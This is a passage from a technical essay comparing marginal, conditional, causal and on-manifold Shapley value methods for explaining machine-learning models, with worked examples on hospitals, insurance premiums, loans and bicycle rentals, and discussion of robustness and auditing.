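Partial dependence plots are among the methods that Hooker and colleagues advise against when features depend on one another. Yet Zhao and Hastie pointed out, as both Watson and Freiesleben and colleagues report, that the formula for such a plot is the same as one that statisticians use to estimate causal effects from observational data. Pearl's backdoor adjustment gives the mean of $Y$ after somebody sets $X_j$ to $x$ as

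$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_j = x)] = \int \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_j = x,\, X_{-j} = u]\; p(u)\, du.$$

For a predictor that is optimal under squared error, the expectation inside the integral is the prediction $f(x, u)$, so the integral is the model's partial dependence on $X_j$.

The formula is valid only if the other features meet the backdoor criterion. None of them may be an effect of $X_j$, and together they must block every path in the graph between $X_j$ and $Y$ that starts with an arrow into $X_j$. Such paths run through common causes, like disease severity when it determines both a patient's treatment and the chance of death. The following invented hospital has equal numbers of mild and severe cases.

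| Cases | Share treated | Deaths if untreated | Deaths if treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| mild | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| severe | 90% | 50% | 40% |

Treatment lowers the death rate in both groups. But 90% of treated patients are severe cases, so 36.5% of treated patients die, compared with 14% of untreated ones. The conditional partial dependence plot shows these two rates, and someone who read it causally would stop the treatment. The ordinary partial dependence plot gives mild and severe cases equal weight, both with and without treatment. It shows death rates of 22.5% with treatment and 30% without, which are the rates the hospital would see if it treated everybody or nobody.

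The on-manifold curve describes the records correctly but has the wrong sign as an effect, while the usual off-manifold method gives the right effect. So finding causal effects does not require conditional measures, contrary to the literal meaning of Watson's sentence. Unrealistic inputs can still mislead. The hospital had some patients of every kind, so the plot only changed how much each kind counted. If doctors had treated no mild cases, the plot would have depended on the model's predictions for treated mild cases, which could not be checked against the data. In causal inference, the requirement that every group include both treated and untreated people is called positivity.

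The analyst also has to know that the backdoor criterion holds, and cannot tell this from the plot. In the suppressor example, the plot for age has a slope of −1, although age has no effect on the disease. The adjustment fails because blood pressure is an effect of age. In the hospital example, it would fail if doctors had also acted on something they saw but did not record.

### Causal Shapley values and structure among the features

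The value function can take in causal knowledge too. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, replace observing the known features with setting them:

$$v_{\text{causal}}(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)].$$

To show what this changes, they consider a model that uses only the second of two correlated features, $f(x) = \beta x_2$, under four causal structures with the same feature distribution. In a chain, the first feature causes the second. For example, season affects temperature, which the model uses to predict bicycle rentals. In what they call a fork, the second feature causes the first. In the third structure, the features have a hidden common cause, such as genes that lead to both obesity and sleep apnoea. In the fourth, the features affect each other in a cycle.

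With $\beta = 1$, and an expected $X_2$ of 0.8 when $X_1$ is 1, the scores for the record $(1, 1)$ are:

| Structure | Marginal | Conditional | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| chain, $X_1 \to X_2$ | 0 and 1 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.4 and 0.6 |
| fork, $X_2 \to X_1$ | 0 and 1 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0 and 1 |
| hidden common cause | 0 and 1 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0 and 1 |
| cycle | 0 and 1 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.4 and 0.6 |

Only the causal column changes, because the analyst supplied the structure. The proof for two directions requires the conditional column to stay the same. Instead of a complete graph, Heskes and colleagues ask the analyst to arrange the features in groups, with causes before effects, and to state for each group whether the remaining correlations come from a hidden common cause or from mutual influence.

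The researchers tried this on bicycle rentals in Washington, specifying that the season affects the weather. The temperature was about 13 degrees on both 10 October and 3 December 2012, and their model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Marginal Shapley values explained both predictions in nearly the same way, mostly by temperature. Causal Shapley values also attributed part of each prediction to the season, so the explanation reflected that 13 degrees is cool for October and warm for December. The result is convincing because everyone already agrees that seasons affect temperature and not the reverse. The researchers had no causal theory for the relationships among the weather variables, so they treated all correlations among them as mutual influence.

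A variant called asymmetric Shapley values counts only the orderings in which causes come before their effects. Heskes and colleagues found it sensitive to small changes in the assumed graph. For example, suppose a model outputs the XOR of two fair coins, and the coins land differently. The usual Shapley values are ¼ for each coin. If the analyst assumes that the first coin precedes the second, even though neither affects the other, the asymmetric values are 0 for the first and ½ for the second.

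Causal Shapley values describe how the features lead to the model's output, and their calculation doesn't use the real target. Freiesleben and colleagues make this criticism of much of the literature on causal explanations. The table shows the consequence in the suppressor example, giving the scores for the patient with $x = (0, -1)$ and assuming the age component is a cause of blood pressure. It includes do-Shapley values, which use the effect of each intervention on the real target instead of on the prediction.

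| Method | Blood pressure | Age | Causal knowledge the analyst supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| marginal Shapley | 0 | 1 | none |
| conditional Shapley | 0.5 | 0.5 | none |
| causal Shapley | 0.5 | 0.5 | order of the features and source of remaining correlations |
| asymmetric Shapley | 1 | 0 | order of the features |
| cc-Shapley | 0.5 | 0 | graph including the target |
| do-Shapley | 0 | 0 | graph including the target |

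Only the last row shows how changing a feature would affect the disease. Its values are zero because, in this example, blood pressure is an effect of the disease, and age is unrelated to the disease. Martin and Haufe consider the zeros a flaw in do-Shapley, since blood pressure is clearly informative about the disease. They are right about diagnosis, but a doctor choosing a treatment needs to know that changing these features would not change the disease.

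### Intervening on single links

*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides the credit more finely. In its toy example, $X_1$ affects the model's output both directly and through $X_2$, which is the sum of $X_1$ and an independent term. The record being explained has $X_1 = 0.2$ and $X_2 = 0.8$, so 0.2 of $X_2$ comes from $X_1$ and 0.6 comes from the independent term.

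They object that conditional Shapley values reverse the direction of causation. If $X_1$ and the independent part are both uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, observing that $X_2$ is 0.8 lowers the expected value of $X_1$ from 0.5 to 0.4. Conditional Shapley values credit the resulting change in the prediction to $X_2$, although $X_2$ has no effect on $X_1$. They make a related objection to causal Shapley values, because forcing $X_2$ to 0.8 without regard to $X_1$ does not match how that value arose.

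Sun and colleagues' method, DAG-SHAP, treats each arrow in the graph as a separate player in the Shapley calculation. It can pass on the influence of $X_1$ through $X_2$ without changing the direct influence of $X_1$ on the output, or the reverse. A feature should then get credit for its own contribution and its downstream effects, but not for what it inherits from its causes. These are two of the four properties that Sun and colleagues require, and they state that no other method meets all four. Someone who doesn't accept these properties has less reason to prefer DAG-SHAP.

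The method starts from a complete, acyclic causal graph of the features, whose last node is the model's output. Sun and colleagues write that they aim to explain individual predictions, not to estimate causal effects in a population. If the graph is right, the result shows how influence flows through the features into the prediction, but it can't show that there is an arrow from a feature to the real target.

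More detailed causal questions require more prior knowledge. In *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) imagine a bank that checks the credit scores of men and rejects all women. Alice has bad credit and the bank rejects her. Methods like SHAP tend to split the blame about evenly between her sex and her credit, although the bank never checked her credit. Their method assigns more of the blame to her sex by estimating what would have happened if she had been a man who had not failed a credit check. This estimate requires a trained model of the whole causal process. Even if that model is flexible, the original difficulty remains because, as Urbaniak and colleagues note, many mechanisms can fit the same data equally well.

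### Ultra-marginal importance

An analyst who doesn't know the causal graph can still ask the narrower question of whether a feature is connected to the target in that graph. Ultra-marginal feature importance, which Janssen, Guan and Robeva proposed in 2023, aims to answer this question. A feature counts as connected if it causes the target, is an effect of it, or shares a cause with it. A suppressor does not count, because it is linked to the target only through a collider.

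To score a feature, the method first transforms all the other features so that they no longer depend on it. It then measures how much adding the feature to the transformed ones improves a model's prediction of the target. In the blood pressure example, removing the influence of age from the reading $x_1 = z + d$ leaves $z$, which predicts the disease perfectly. Age adds nothing, so its importance is zero. Removing the influence of blood pressure from age, $x_2$, leaves $(d - z)/2$. This explains half of the variance of $y$, and adding $x_1$ explains the rest, so the importance of blood pressure is one half.

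The method also works on XOR, where looking at one feature at a time fails. The two coins are already independent, so the method has no dependence to remove, and adding either coin to the other raises the explained variance from zero to 100%.

This method requires the least prior causal knowledge of those discussed here. It assumes that the transformation removes the dependence without destroying other information, and that the model trained afterwards can find the information that remains. Because the method trains new models on altered data, it describes the dataset rather than any particular predictor. It uses no information about causal direction, so it cannot identify that direction. For example, $X$ has an importance of 0.36 in both of the processes that opened this section, although $X$ causes $Y$ in one and $Y$ causes $X$ in the other.

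## The objection that off-manifold behaviour belongs to the model

On-manifold explanations are the same for all models that give the same outputs on the data, because they don't depend on what a model does with inputs that never occur. The argument that these explanations describe the data relies on this property, but critics consider it a defect. A trained model returns an output for any input, and in their view an explanation of the model has to cover those outputs too.

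### Real features and the numbers in a form

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, trace the dispute to a confusion between a person's real features, such as how long they have driven, and the numbers that the program receives. The two normally match, but anyone can change a number in a form without changing the person. The program's output depends only on the numbers, so its inputs cause its output regardless of the causal relations in the outside world.

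To measure the effect of the inputs in a coalition $S$, an analyst sets them to $x_S$ and leaves the others alone. This cuts the link between those inputs and the real features that they usually record. The remaining inputs still record real features, so they keep their usual joint distribution, including the correlations among themselves. The mean output is then

$$\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})] = v_{\text{marg}}(S).$$

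The equation requires no causal graph of the features, because the only causal fact it uses is that inputs cause the output. In the causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues, the same notation instead means setting the real features, which could change other features as well.

Janzing and colleagues conclude that the marginal value function is the right way to drop a feature. In their view, the 2017 paper on SHAP was wrong to define the conditional version, though it computed the marginal one. They wanted to discourage others from "improving" SHAP with better estimates of the conditional distribution, as Aas and colleagues had done.

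### A model that reads one of two identical features

Their example has two features that are always equal, and both are 0 or both are 1 with equal probability. The model is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, which never uses $x_2$. For the record $(1, 1)$, the two value functions are:

| Known features | Marginal value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| none | ½ | ½ |
| $x_1 = 1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2 = 1$ | ½ | 1 |
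| both | 1 | 1 |

They differ only in the third row. Knowing that $x_2$ is 1 reveals that $x_1$ is 1, so the conditional value rises to 1. The marginal value function draws $x_1$ at random, and half of the time it evaluates the model on $(0, 1)$, which never occurs. The conditional Shapley values are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1 - \tfrac12) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = \tfrac14, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(1 - \tfrac12) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = \tfrac14,$$

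and the marginal ones are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1 - \tfrac12) + \tfrac12(1 - \tfrac12) = \tfrac12, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(\tfrac12 - \tfrac12) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = 0.$$

Janzing and colleagues regard the ¼ for $x_2$ as plainly wrong, because changing $x_2$ can't affect the output.

They also ran numerical tests on linear models. Some used simulated normal features, with one of three coefficients, or three of ten, set to zero. Another used real smartphone measurements of human movement, with three randomly chosen features predicting a fourth. They defined a feature's correct score as its coefficient times its distance from the mean, and marginal values came closer to this score than conditional ones. But for a linear model that formula is the marginal Shapley value, so this result was almost guaranteed. The case for marginal values therefore depends on the causal argument and the example.

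### The axiom that an unused feature gets zero

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, had already stated the intuition behind the example as an axiom, which they call Dummy. If changing feature $i$ never changes the model's output, whatever the values of the other features, then it must get a score of zero. Marginal Shapley values satisfy this axiom, but conditional ones do not.

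Shapley's formula still satisfies his original axiom of the same name, which concerns the value function $v$ and says that a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing. In the example, adding $x_2$ to the empty coalition raises the conditional value function from ½ to 1, so the original axiom does not require $x_2$ to get nothing. Only the restated version, about the model $f$, fails. Janzing and colleagues explain this and reply that users care about $f$.

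Marginal values fail a different axiom, symmetry, when it is restated in the same way. Shapley's version gives equal scores to players who contribute equally to every coalition. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the symmetric model $f = x_1 + x_2$ with two independent features, each equal to 1 or 2. The first is 2 with probability $p$ and the second with probability $q$. For the record $(2, 2)$, the scores are $1 - p$ and $1 - q$. If $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.5$, two equal inputs to a symmetric model get scores of 0.1 and 0.5. Janzing and colleagues don't see this as a problem, because a value further from its average does more to explain an unusual output.

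That reply is reasonable, but it shows that a score has to satisfy an axiom about $f$ only if the axiom suits the score's purpose. Chen and colleagues make this point about Dummy. A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response has no reason to insist that a gene scores zero just because one model left it out.

*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) weakens the axiom so that a feature must get zero only if neither the model's output nor the density of the data depends on it. Its method multiplies the model's output on each spliced input by the density there, so the product is zero for impossible inputs. In the example, with $(0, 0)$ as the reference point, the product is ½ for the full record and 0 for every other coalition, which gives each feature ¼. The method satisfies this weaker axiom, but like the conditional values it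 can't show which of the two features the model uses.

### What the scores leave out

A second model is $f = x_2$, and a third averages the two features. All three models make the same prediction for every record.

| Model | Marginal values at $(1, 1)$ | Conditional values at $(1, 1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | ½ and 0 | ¼ and ¼ |
| $x_2$ | 0 and ½ | ¼ and ¼ |
| $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ | ¼ and ¼ | ¼ and ¼ |

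The conditional values are the same in every row, so they can describe the data. But the rows differ in which feature the model uses, and the conditional values don't show that. An explanation that is the same for all models that agree on the data can't show how those models differ. So if on-manifold scores explain both the model and the data, they explain only as much of the model as the data determine.

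The omission starts to matter when the data change. The insurer's four customers all began driving at 18, and three premium formulas agree on what each of them should be charged. Suppose a 40-year-old with two years of driving experience applies. Such a person is ordinary, but nobody in the records is like them.

| Formula | Scores of the youngest customer, marginal (age, experience) | Same, conditional | Premium for the new customer |
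|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 − 10 × age − 20 × experience | 150, 300 | 225, 225 | 1,560 |
| 1,460 + 20 × age − 50 × experience | −300, 750 | 225, 225 | 2,160 |
| 1,820 − 30 × experience | 0, 450 | 225, 225 | 1,760 |

The marginal scores give some warning. In the second row, the youngest customer's age lowers the premium by 300, so this formula must charge people more as they get older. The conditional scores give no indication that the formulas will disagree by up to 600. These scores would begin to differ once the insurer had collected records of people who started late, but it would already have billed those people.

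Debugging raises the same problem. Suppose a fault in the data-collection software fills the second column with zeros. The outputs of the model $f = x_1$ are unchanged, while $f = x_2$ returns 0 for everyone. To predict which faults would be serious, an engineer has to know which columns the model reads.

These cases show that a model's behaviour off the manifold can matter, but not that marginal Shapley values are the best way to study it. Those values average over combinations drawn at random, which may be quite different from those that occur after deployment. An insurer that expects more late starters can simply run the model on examples of them.

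A Shapley value can reveal little about how a model uses its inputs, even when the features are uncorrelated. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, give the example of a model that multiplies independent features, each with a mean of zero. Every feature gets the same score, even if one has a far larger value than the others. For the record $(10, 0.1)$, the output is 1 and both scores are ½.

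### Loan applicants

A person denied a loan may want to know what to change. Chen and colleagues tested which scores are more useful for this, using records from LendingClub, a site where individuals lend to one another. They trained a logistic regression to predict default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one at a time in that order. After each change, they measured the drop in the predicted log odds of default, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the predicted probability.

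Changing features according to the marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk far more than changing them according to the conditional one. Conditional values also credit features that the model barely uses, and changing those has little effect on the prediction.

As with the tests on linear models above, the scoring method favours marginal values. The log odds in a logistic regression are a linear function of the features, so setting a feature to its average changes them by exactly that feature's marginal Shapley value, and no other ranking could lower the predicted risk faster. The experiment still shows that the choice between marginal and conditional values has a large effect on real loan data, where the conditional ranking could have turned out to be nearly as good.

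The experiment also changes one number at a time, which people often can't do. For example, an applicant who pays off a loan with savings changes several features at once. Chen and colleagues also measured only the predicted risk, and as the example of the hospital visitor with the cough drops showed, a more favourable prediction need not mean a better outcome.

Outside linear models, a marginal score can mislead an applicant even about the model itself. Kumar and colleagues use the model $f(x) = 2 - (x - 1)^2$ with a single feature drawn from a standard normal distribution. The average output is 0, so a person with $x = 1$, whose output is 2, has a Shapley value of 2. Any change to $x$ would lower this person's output, because 2 is the model's maximum. Yet a positive score for an above-average value suggests that raising $x$ further would help. The score compares the person's output with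 the average and does not measure the effect of changing $x$.

### A score for a feature outside the model

The clearest example of an explanation crediting a feature the model doesn't use comes from a model of mortality. Chen and colleagues used a national health survey of 25,535 Americans to predict who would die within five years. Their linear model used age, income relative to the poverty line, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. They left out body mass index, but computed Shapley values for it along with the four inputs.

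Body mass index had a marginal score of zero for everyone, but its conditional scores were nonzero because it is correlated with the features the model does use. Including it also lowered the importance of the other features compared with an explanation that included only the four inputs.

A score for a column that the program never receives makes little sense for someone who wants to know how the program works, but Chen and colleagues see a use for it. A lender may delete a sensitive feature such as race while its model reconstructs the same information from other features. A conditional score for the deleted feature can reveal this, although they note that simpler methods, such as looking at correlations, can too.

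### The case for counting indirect influence

Frye and colleagues defend conditional values on similar grounds, since they care about the information a model uses and not its algebraic form. To see why the form can mislead, suppose that $x_1$ in the earlier example records whether an applicant is a woman, $x_2$ records part-time work, and among past applicants every woman and no man worked part-time. An output of 1 means the bank refuses the loan. The models $f = x_1$ and $f = x_2$ both refuse every woman who applied. The marginal score for sex is ½ under the first and 0 under the second, even though they treat these women identically. Frye and colleagues' two census networks, only one of which had a marginal score for sex, were a realistic version of this example.

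Both sides are right about this bank. The two models did the same harm to past applicants, but they would treat a woman with a full-time job differently. An auditor investigating past decisions needs the answer that is the same for both models. An auditor deciding whether the bank may keep using its model also needs to know how they differ.

Frye and colleagues add that marginal values do not provide a controlled study of algebraic dependence, because they run a complex model on inputs it was not trained to handle. Extrapolation errors can dominate the scores, as the housing data showed. A model can also be designed to deceive an auditor. Kumar and colleagues describe work in which a model discriminates on real records but behaves differently on the spliced inputs that SHAP generates, which makes it look fair in the explanation. The marginal values accurately reflect the model's behaviour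 on those inputs, but the auditor still reaches the wrong conclusion.

Kumar and colleagues call the wider disagreement the "indirect influence" debate. Adler and colleagues hold that a feature has influence if other features carry the same information. Their view suits cases like redlining, in which lenders exclude a racial group by refusing whole neighbourhoods, without recording anyone's race. Merrick and Taly, by contrast, find it paradoxical to credit a feature that has no effect on the output. Kumar and colleagues take neither side and call the choice a catch-22, because marginal values depend on untrained regions of the model and conditional values require a further model of how the features are related.

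Conditional values have another difficulty that better estimation would not remove. If unused features can get credit, someone has to decide which unused features to include. Suppose that a model outputs 1 only if two independent features $A$ and $B$ are both 1, and that each is 1 half of the time. For the record $(1, 1)$, each has a score of ⅜. Now add a column $C$ that is always equal to $B$:

| Features in the explanation | $A$ | $B$ | $C$ |
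|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ and $B$ | 0.375 | 0.375 | not included |
| $A$, $B$ and $C$, conditional | 0.417 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| $A$, $B$ and $C$, marginal | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 |

The model and its predictions are the same in every row. If $B$ is a protected attribute, it gets as much credit as $A$ in one audit and less than half as much in another. Even $B$ and $C$ together get less credit than $B$ had alone. An organisation under investigation could reduce the apparent importance of any feature by adding near-copies of it to the audit. Marginal values avoid this if the model uses only $B$, but then they give no credit to $C$, which would be a problem if $C$ were the protected attribute.

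For a single protected attribute, an auditor can compare the average prediction for each group instead of using Shapley values. This average is the conditional value of that one feature, and it does not change when somebody adds another column.

### Auditing a model and learning from it

Freiesleben and colleagues think that much of the controversy comes from confusing auditing with scientific inference. An auditor already has correct answers, or legal and ethical standards, and checks the model against them, while a scientist hopes that the model has picked up something people don't yet know.

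They also say that the audit has to come first, and that a scientist should rely on a model only after several rounds of checking and improvement. A scientist may therefore need both kinds of explanation at different stages. Strange behaviour on impossible inputs does not change conditional scores, but it can lead an analyst to a coding error or a leaked answer that affects real records too.

Janzing and colleagues' argument is sound for questions about the program, but it does not show that the marginal version is right in general. Their distinction between real features and inputs also supports the opposing side. If intervening on inputs reveals only how the program works, a marginal score cannot be evidence about the real features either.

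### Explaining a model without access to it

*ExplainerPFN* (Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) takes faithfulness to the data to its limit by estimating feature attributions from a table of records and the model's predictions for them, without running the model. The method is meant for people such as rejected loan applicants or regulators, who may see a company's decisions but not its software.

ExplainerPFN is a neural network trained to predict a model's SHAP values from the records and the model's predictions alone. Its training examples came from many artificial datasets, each generated from a random causal graph. A smaller network was trained on each dataset, and its SHAP values served as the targets. Given a new table of records and predictions, ExplainerPFN produces scores, and a final step adjusts them so that those for each prediction add up to that prediction minus a baseline.

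Many models with different SHAP values could have produced the same predictions, so the table does not determine those values. Fonseca and Stoyanovich acknowledge this and aim for the average score over the models that are plausible given the training examples, which they describe as true to the data by necessity. For the two identical features above, an ideal version of the method that assigned equal probability to $f = x_1$ and $f = x_2$ would average marginal scores of (½, 0) and (0, ½) to get ¼ for each feature, the same as the conditional values. This agreement depends on the symmetry of the example. In general, the average depends on which models the artificial datasets made common.

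Fonseca and Stoyanovich tested the method on eleven public datasets by comparing its scores with the SHAP values of random forests. The correlation ranged from 0.10 to 0.90. On three datasets the method's scores correlated better than those of every competing method, although the competitors were given between two and ten of the true SHAP values. In a case study on public health insurance, the correlation was 0.32, and the method greatly overstated the contribution of age. It generally recovered the order and direction of effects better than their size, and it did worse as the number of features grew. They recommend it as a triage tool when nobody can access the model.

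They write that conditional and on-manifold methods, unlike theirs, need access to the model, but some do not. Frye and colleagues' surrogate learns conditional values from complete, real records and the model's outputs on them, and a table of past decisions already contains both. Li and Ting's method needs only the predicted classes. Conditional Shapley values depend only on the data distribution and the predictions on it, so in principle anyone with enough records could compute them without access to the model.

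An on-manifold explanation still describes the model in a limited sense. Two banks with the same applicants but different decisions would get different scores, so the scores describe what each bank's model did. But if the banks made the same decisions by different rules, the scores would be identical. The scores also become less specific to a particular model as models improve, because all optimal predictors have the same conditional Shapley values.

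### Positions from 2024 to 2026

Some authors still think one version is correct. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) extends Janzing and colleagues' argument and calls the conditional approach fundamentally flawed. It compares conditional values with asymmetric ones, in which causes must come first. In the example with two identical features, assuming that $x_1$ causes $x_2$ gives scores of ½ and 0, and assuming the reverse gives 0 and ½. The conditional values are the average of these two results. The paper concludes that conditional values treat a correlation as causation in both directions.

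The arithmetic is right, but every Shapley value for two features is an average over the two orders in which they can be added. The causal reading comes from how one interprets those orders, and Frye and colleagues claim only that their scores show associations. The paper also describes the problems with marginal values as practical ones that analysts can often at least partly fix, even when some combinations of features are impossible. More data can help when a combination is rare, but when it can't occur, there is no correct prediction for the model to learn.

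Surveys and methods papers from 2026 more often treat the choice between conditional and marginal Shapley values as depending on the question. Gnasso considers conditional values relevant for finding which features carry information about the prediction under the distribution that generated the data, as opposed to the effect of intervening on them. For that question, extrapolation is a real drawback of the marginal version and not just a computational shortcut. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* goes further and argues that every attribution method makes assumptions, so asking which of two disagreeing methods is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. It recommends that every paper reporting Shapley values name the version it computed.

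Others look for versions in between. *RelShap* (2026) uses known rules in a database, such as one column determining another. If two columns determine each other, it splits the credit evenly between them. If only the first determines the second, it moves some of the second column's credit to the first. The approach needs exact rules, so statistical correlations are not enough. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* does not consider marginal values.

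Few of these papers test whether the choice helps the people who read the scores. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* tested eight versions of the Shapley value, including marginal and conditional ones. Its 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 reviews of cases from fraud detection and other risk datasets, with or without an explanation. No version made their decisions more accurate, but explanations consistently made participants more confident. The study left out on-manifold methods that need a generative model, because they are too slow for live fraud screening, and its conditional version only gave more weight to similar records. A better estimate of the conditional distribution might help analysts more, but nothing in the study suggests that it would.

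## Intervening on features without leaving the data

Janzing and colleagues argued that an analyst should set some of a model's inputs and leave the others unchanged, so that a feature gets no credit for the information it carries about the others. Changing inputs this way often produces impossible combinations. Conditional values avoid those combinations but give credit to features the model doesn't use. Several researchers have looked for a score that is still based on changing inputs this way but uses the model's output only where there are data.

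### Weighting the output by density

Joint Baseline Shapley, the method that *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* proposes, gives unrealistic inputs little weight instead of excluding them. It takes the unknown features from a fixed reference record $x'$, such as the average record, and multiplies the model's output by the joint density $p$:

$$v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\; p(x_S, x'_{\bar S}).$$

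A random version averages over many reference records.

The paper derives this formula from a list of axioms, one of which is a robustness condition. Take two models $f_1$ and $f_2$ and suppose that

$$\max_x\, |f_1(x) - f_2(x)|\, p(x) \le \delta.$$

The models may then differ a lot where data are rare, but only slightly where data are common. A value function is robust if, for some constant $T$, its values for the two models never differ by more than $T\delta$. Joint Baseline Shapley meets this density-weighted condition with $T = 1$, because its values for the two models differ by exactly the gap between their outputs at one point times the density there.

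Conditional values do not meet this requirement. Suppose that two features are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, that $f_1 = x_1$, and that $f_2$ equals $f_1$ except that it adds 100 when $x_2$ is at least 5. The density where the functions differ is at most $6 \times 10^{-7}$, so $\delta$ is only 0.00006. But for a record with $x_2 = 5$, the conditional value of knowing $x_2$ alone is 0 under $f_1$ and 100 under $f_2$, because $f_2$ adds 100 to every record with that value of $x_2$.

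The drawback of Joint Baseline Shapley is that it explains the product of the model and the density. Taufiq and colleagues show this with two independent standard normal features and the model $f(x) = \exp(x_1^2/2)$. Multiplying by the density gives

$$f(x)\,p(x) = e^{x_1^2/2} \cdot \frac{1}{2\pi}\, e^{-(x_1^2 + x_2^2)/2} = \frac{1}{2\pi}\, e^{-x_2^2/2},$$

which no longer contains $x_1$. With $(0, 0)$ as the reference and $(1, 1)$ as the record, $x_1$ scores 0 and $x_2$ scores −0.06, although the model uses only $x_1$. Without the density, the same calculation gives 0.65 and 0.

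An experiment with photographs supports the same conclusion. *Threading the Needle* blanked out the highest-scoring pixels first and measured the average output that remained, so lower is better. When the measure was the product of output and density, Joint Baseline Shapley scored 0.207, the same method without the density scored 0.270, and conditional values scored 0.348. When the measure was the model's output alone, the method without the density did best, at 0.504 against 0.549.

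The method takes little compute because it needs an estimate of the density but not of any conditional distribution. For the photographs, training the density estimate took 74 seconds, and training a surrogate for the conditional values took 2,976 seconds.

*Threading the Needle* also reports that its Joint Baseline scores are harder to manipulate. In a census model that predicted income partly from sex, the researchers reversed the effect of sex where data were rare, leaving over 99% of the predictions unchanged. The Joint Baseline score for sex hardly changed, but the conditional scores fell by more than half. Frye and colleagues had found similar conditional scores before and after a comparable change. The two results are compatible because the later experiment tested how the conditional scores are estimated as well as how they are defined. For one conditional method, the researchers retrained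 the surrogate to hide the effect of sex. For the other, they used a density estimate that never reached zero, so impossible inputs kept some weight.

### ManifoldShap

Taufiq and colleagues draw a sharp boundary instead. Their method, ManifoldShap, sets the known features by intervention and then keeps only the inputs inside a chosen region $\mathcal{Z}$:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S),\, X \in \mathcal{Z}].$$

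If the intervention sets the model's inputs, the analyst takes the unknown features from random records, as in the marginal value function, and discards every combination outside $\mathcal{Z}$ before averaging. If it sets the real features, as in causal Shapley values, the analyst also needs a causal graph.

In practice, a classifier $\hat g$ marks the region. It returns a number near 1 for inputs inside and near 0 for inputs outside, which gives the estimate

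$$v(S) \approx \frac{\mathbb{E}[f(X)\,\hat g(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]}{\mathbb{E}[\hat g(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]}.$$

One way to build the classifier is to change randomly chosen features in real records and train a model to tell the altered records from the originals. Another is to estimate the data's density and apply a threshold, usually set to keep a fixed share of the data, such as 99.9%.

A classifier only has to get the boundary right, so errors in the density matter less than for Joint Baseline Shapley. Taufiq and colleagues tested this with 50 strongly correlated features and a model that used only the first one inside the region. ManifoldShap correctly ranked the first feature highest for 80% of records with a poor density estimate and 81% with the true density. The random version of Joint Baseline Shapley did so for 18% and 13%, respectively.

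### Robust to which changes?

Density-weighted robustness limits how far two models may differ at every input that can occur, however rare. Taufiq and colleagues also want protection when a model changes without limit outside some region $\mathcal{Z}'$. Their second definition, subspace robustness, requires that if

$$\sup_{x \in \mathcal{Z}'} |f_1(x) - f_2(x)| \le \delta,$$

then the two values differ by at most $T\delta$, whatever the models do elsewhere. ManifoldShap satisfies this with $T = 1$ if its own region lies within $\mathcal{Z}'$, because it averages only outputs from that region.

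Conditional Shapley values fail, and the empty coalition is enough to prove this. When no features are known, the conditional value is the model's average output over all the data. Suppose that $\mathcal{Z}'$ holds 99.9% of the data and that $f_2$ equals $f_1$ inside $\mathcal{Z}'$ but is larger by $K$ outside it. The average output of $f_2$ is then $0.001K$ higher than that of $f_1$, and $K$ can be arbitrarily large.

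This result is compatible with the proof that conditional values ignore a model's behaviour off the manifold, because the two use different manifolds. The proof's manifold contains every input that can occur. The region used here holds only 99.9% of the data, and conditional values also depend on the model's output for the remaining 0.1%. They ignore the model's output only on inputs that cannot occur.

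How much the rare records matter depends on what is known. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, prove a bound for any method that fills in unknown features at random. If neither model's output ever exceeds $B$ in size, the two values differ by at most

$$\delta\, Q + 2B\,(1 - Q),$$

where $Q$ is the probability that the filled-in input lies in the region where the models nearly agree. For the empty coalition above, $Q$ is 0.999, so if outputs lie between −1 and 1, the second term is only 0.002. But $Q$ can be much lower for an unusual record. Take two standard normal features with a correlation of 0.85 and the smallest region that holds 99.9% of the data. If the only known value is $x_2 = 3.5$, about 21% of the values that the conditional distribution supplies for $x_1$ fall outside the region.

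| How the model changes | Marginal | Conditional | Joint Baseline | ManifoldShap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| only on impossible inputs | can change without limit | no change | no change | no change |
| little, after weighting by density | can change without limit | can change without limit | bounded | bounded, if a density threshold defines the region |
| little inside a region with 99.9% of the data | can change without limit | can change without limit | can change without limit | bounded, if it uses that region |

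ManifoldShap's density-weighted guarantee is weak when the region is large. Its constant is $T = 1/\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the density threshold. For the region just described, $\epsilon$ is about 0.0003 and $T$ is about 3,300.

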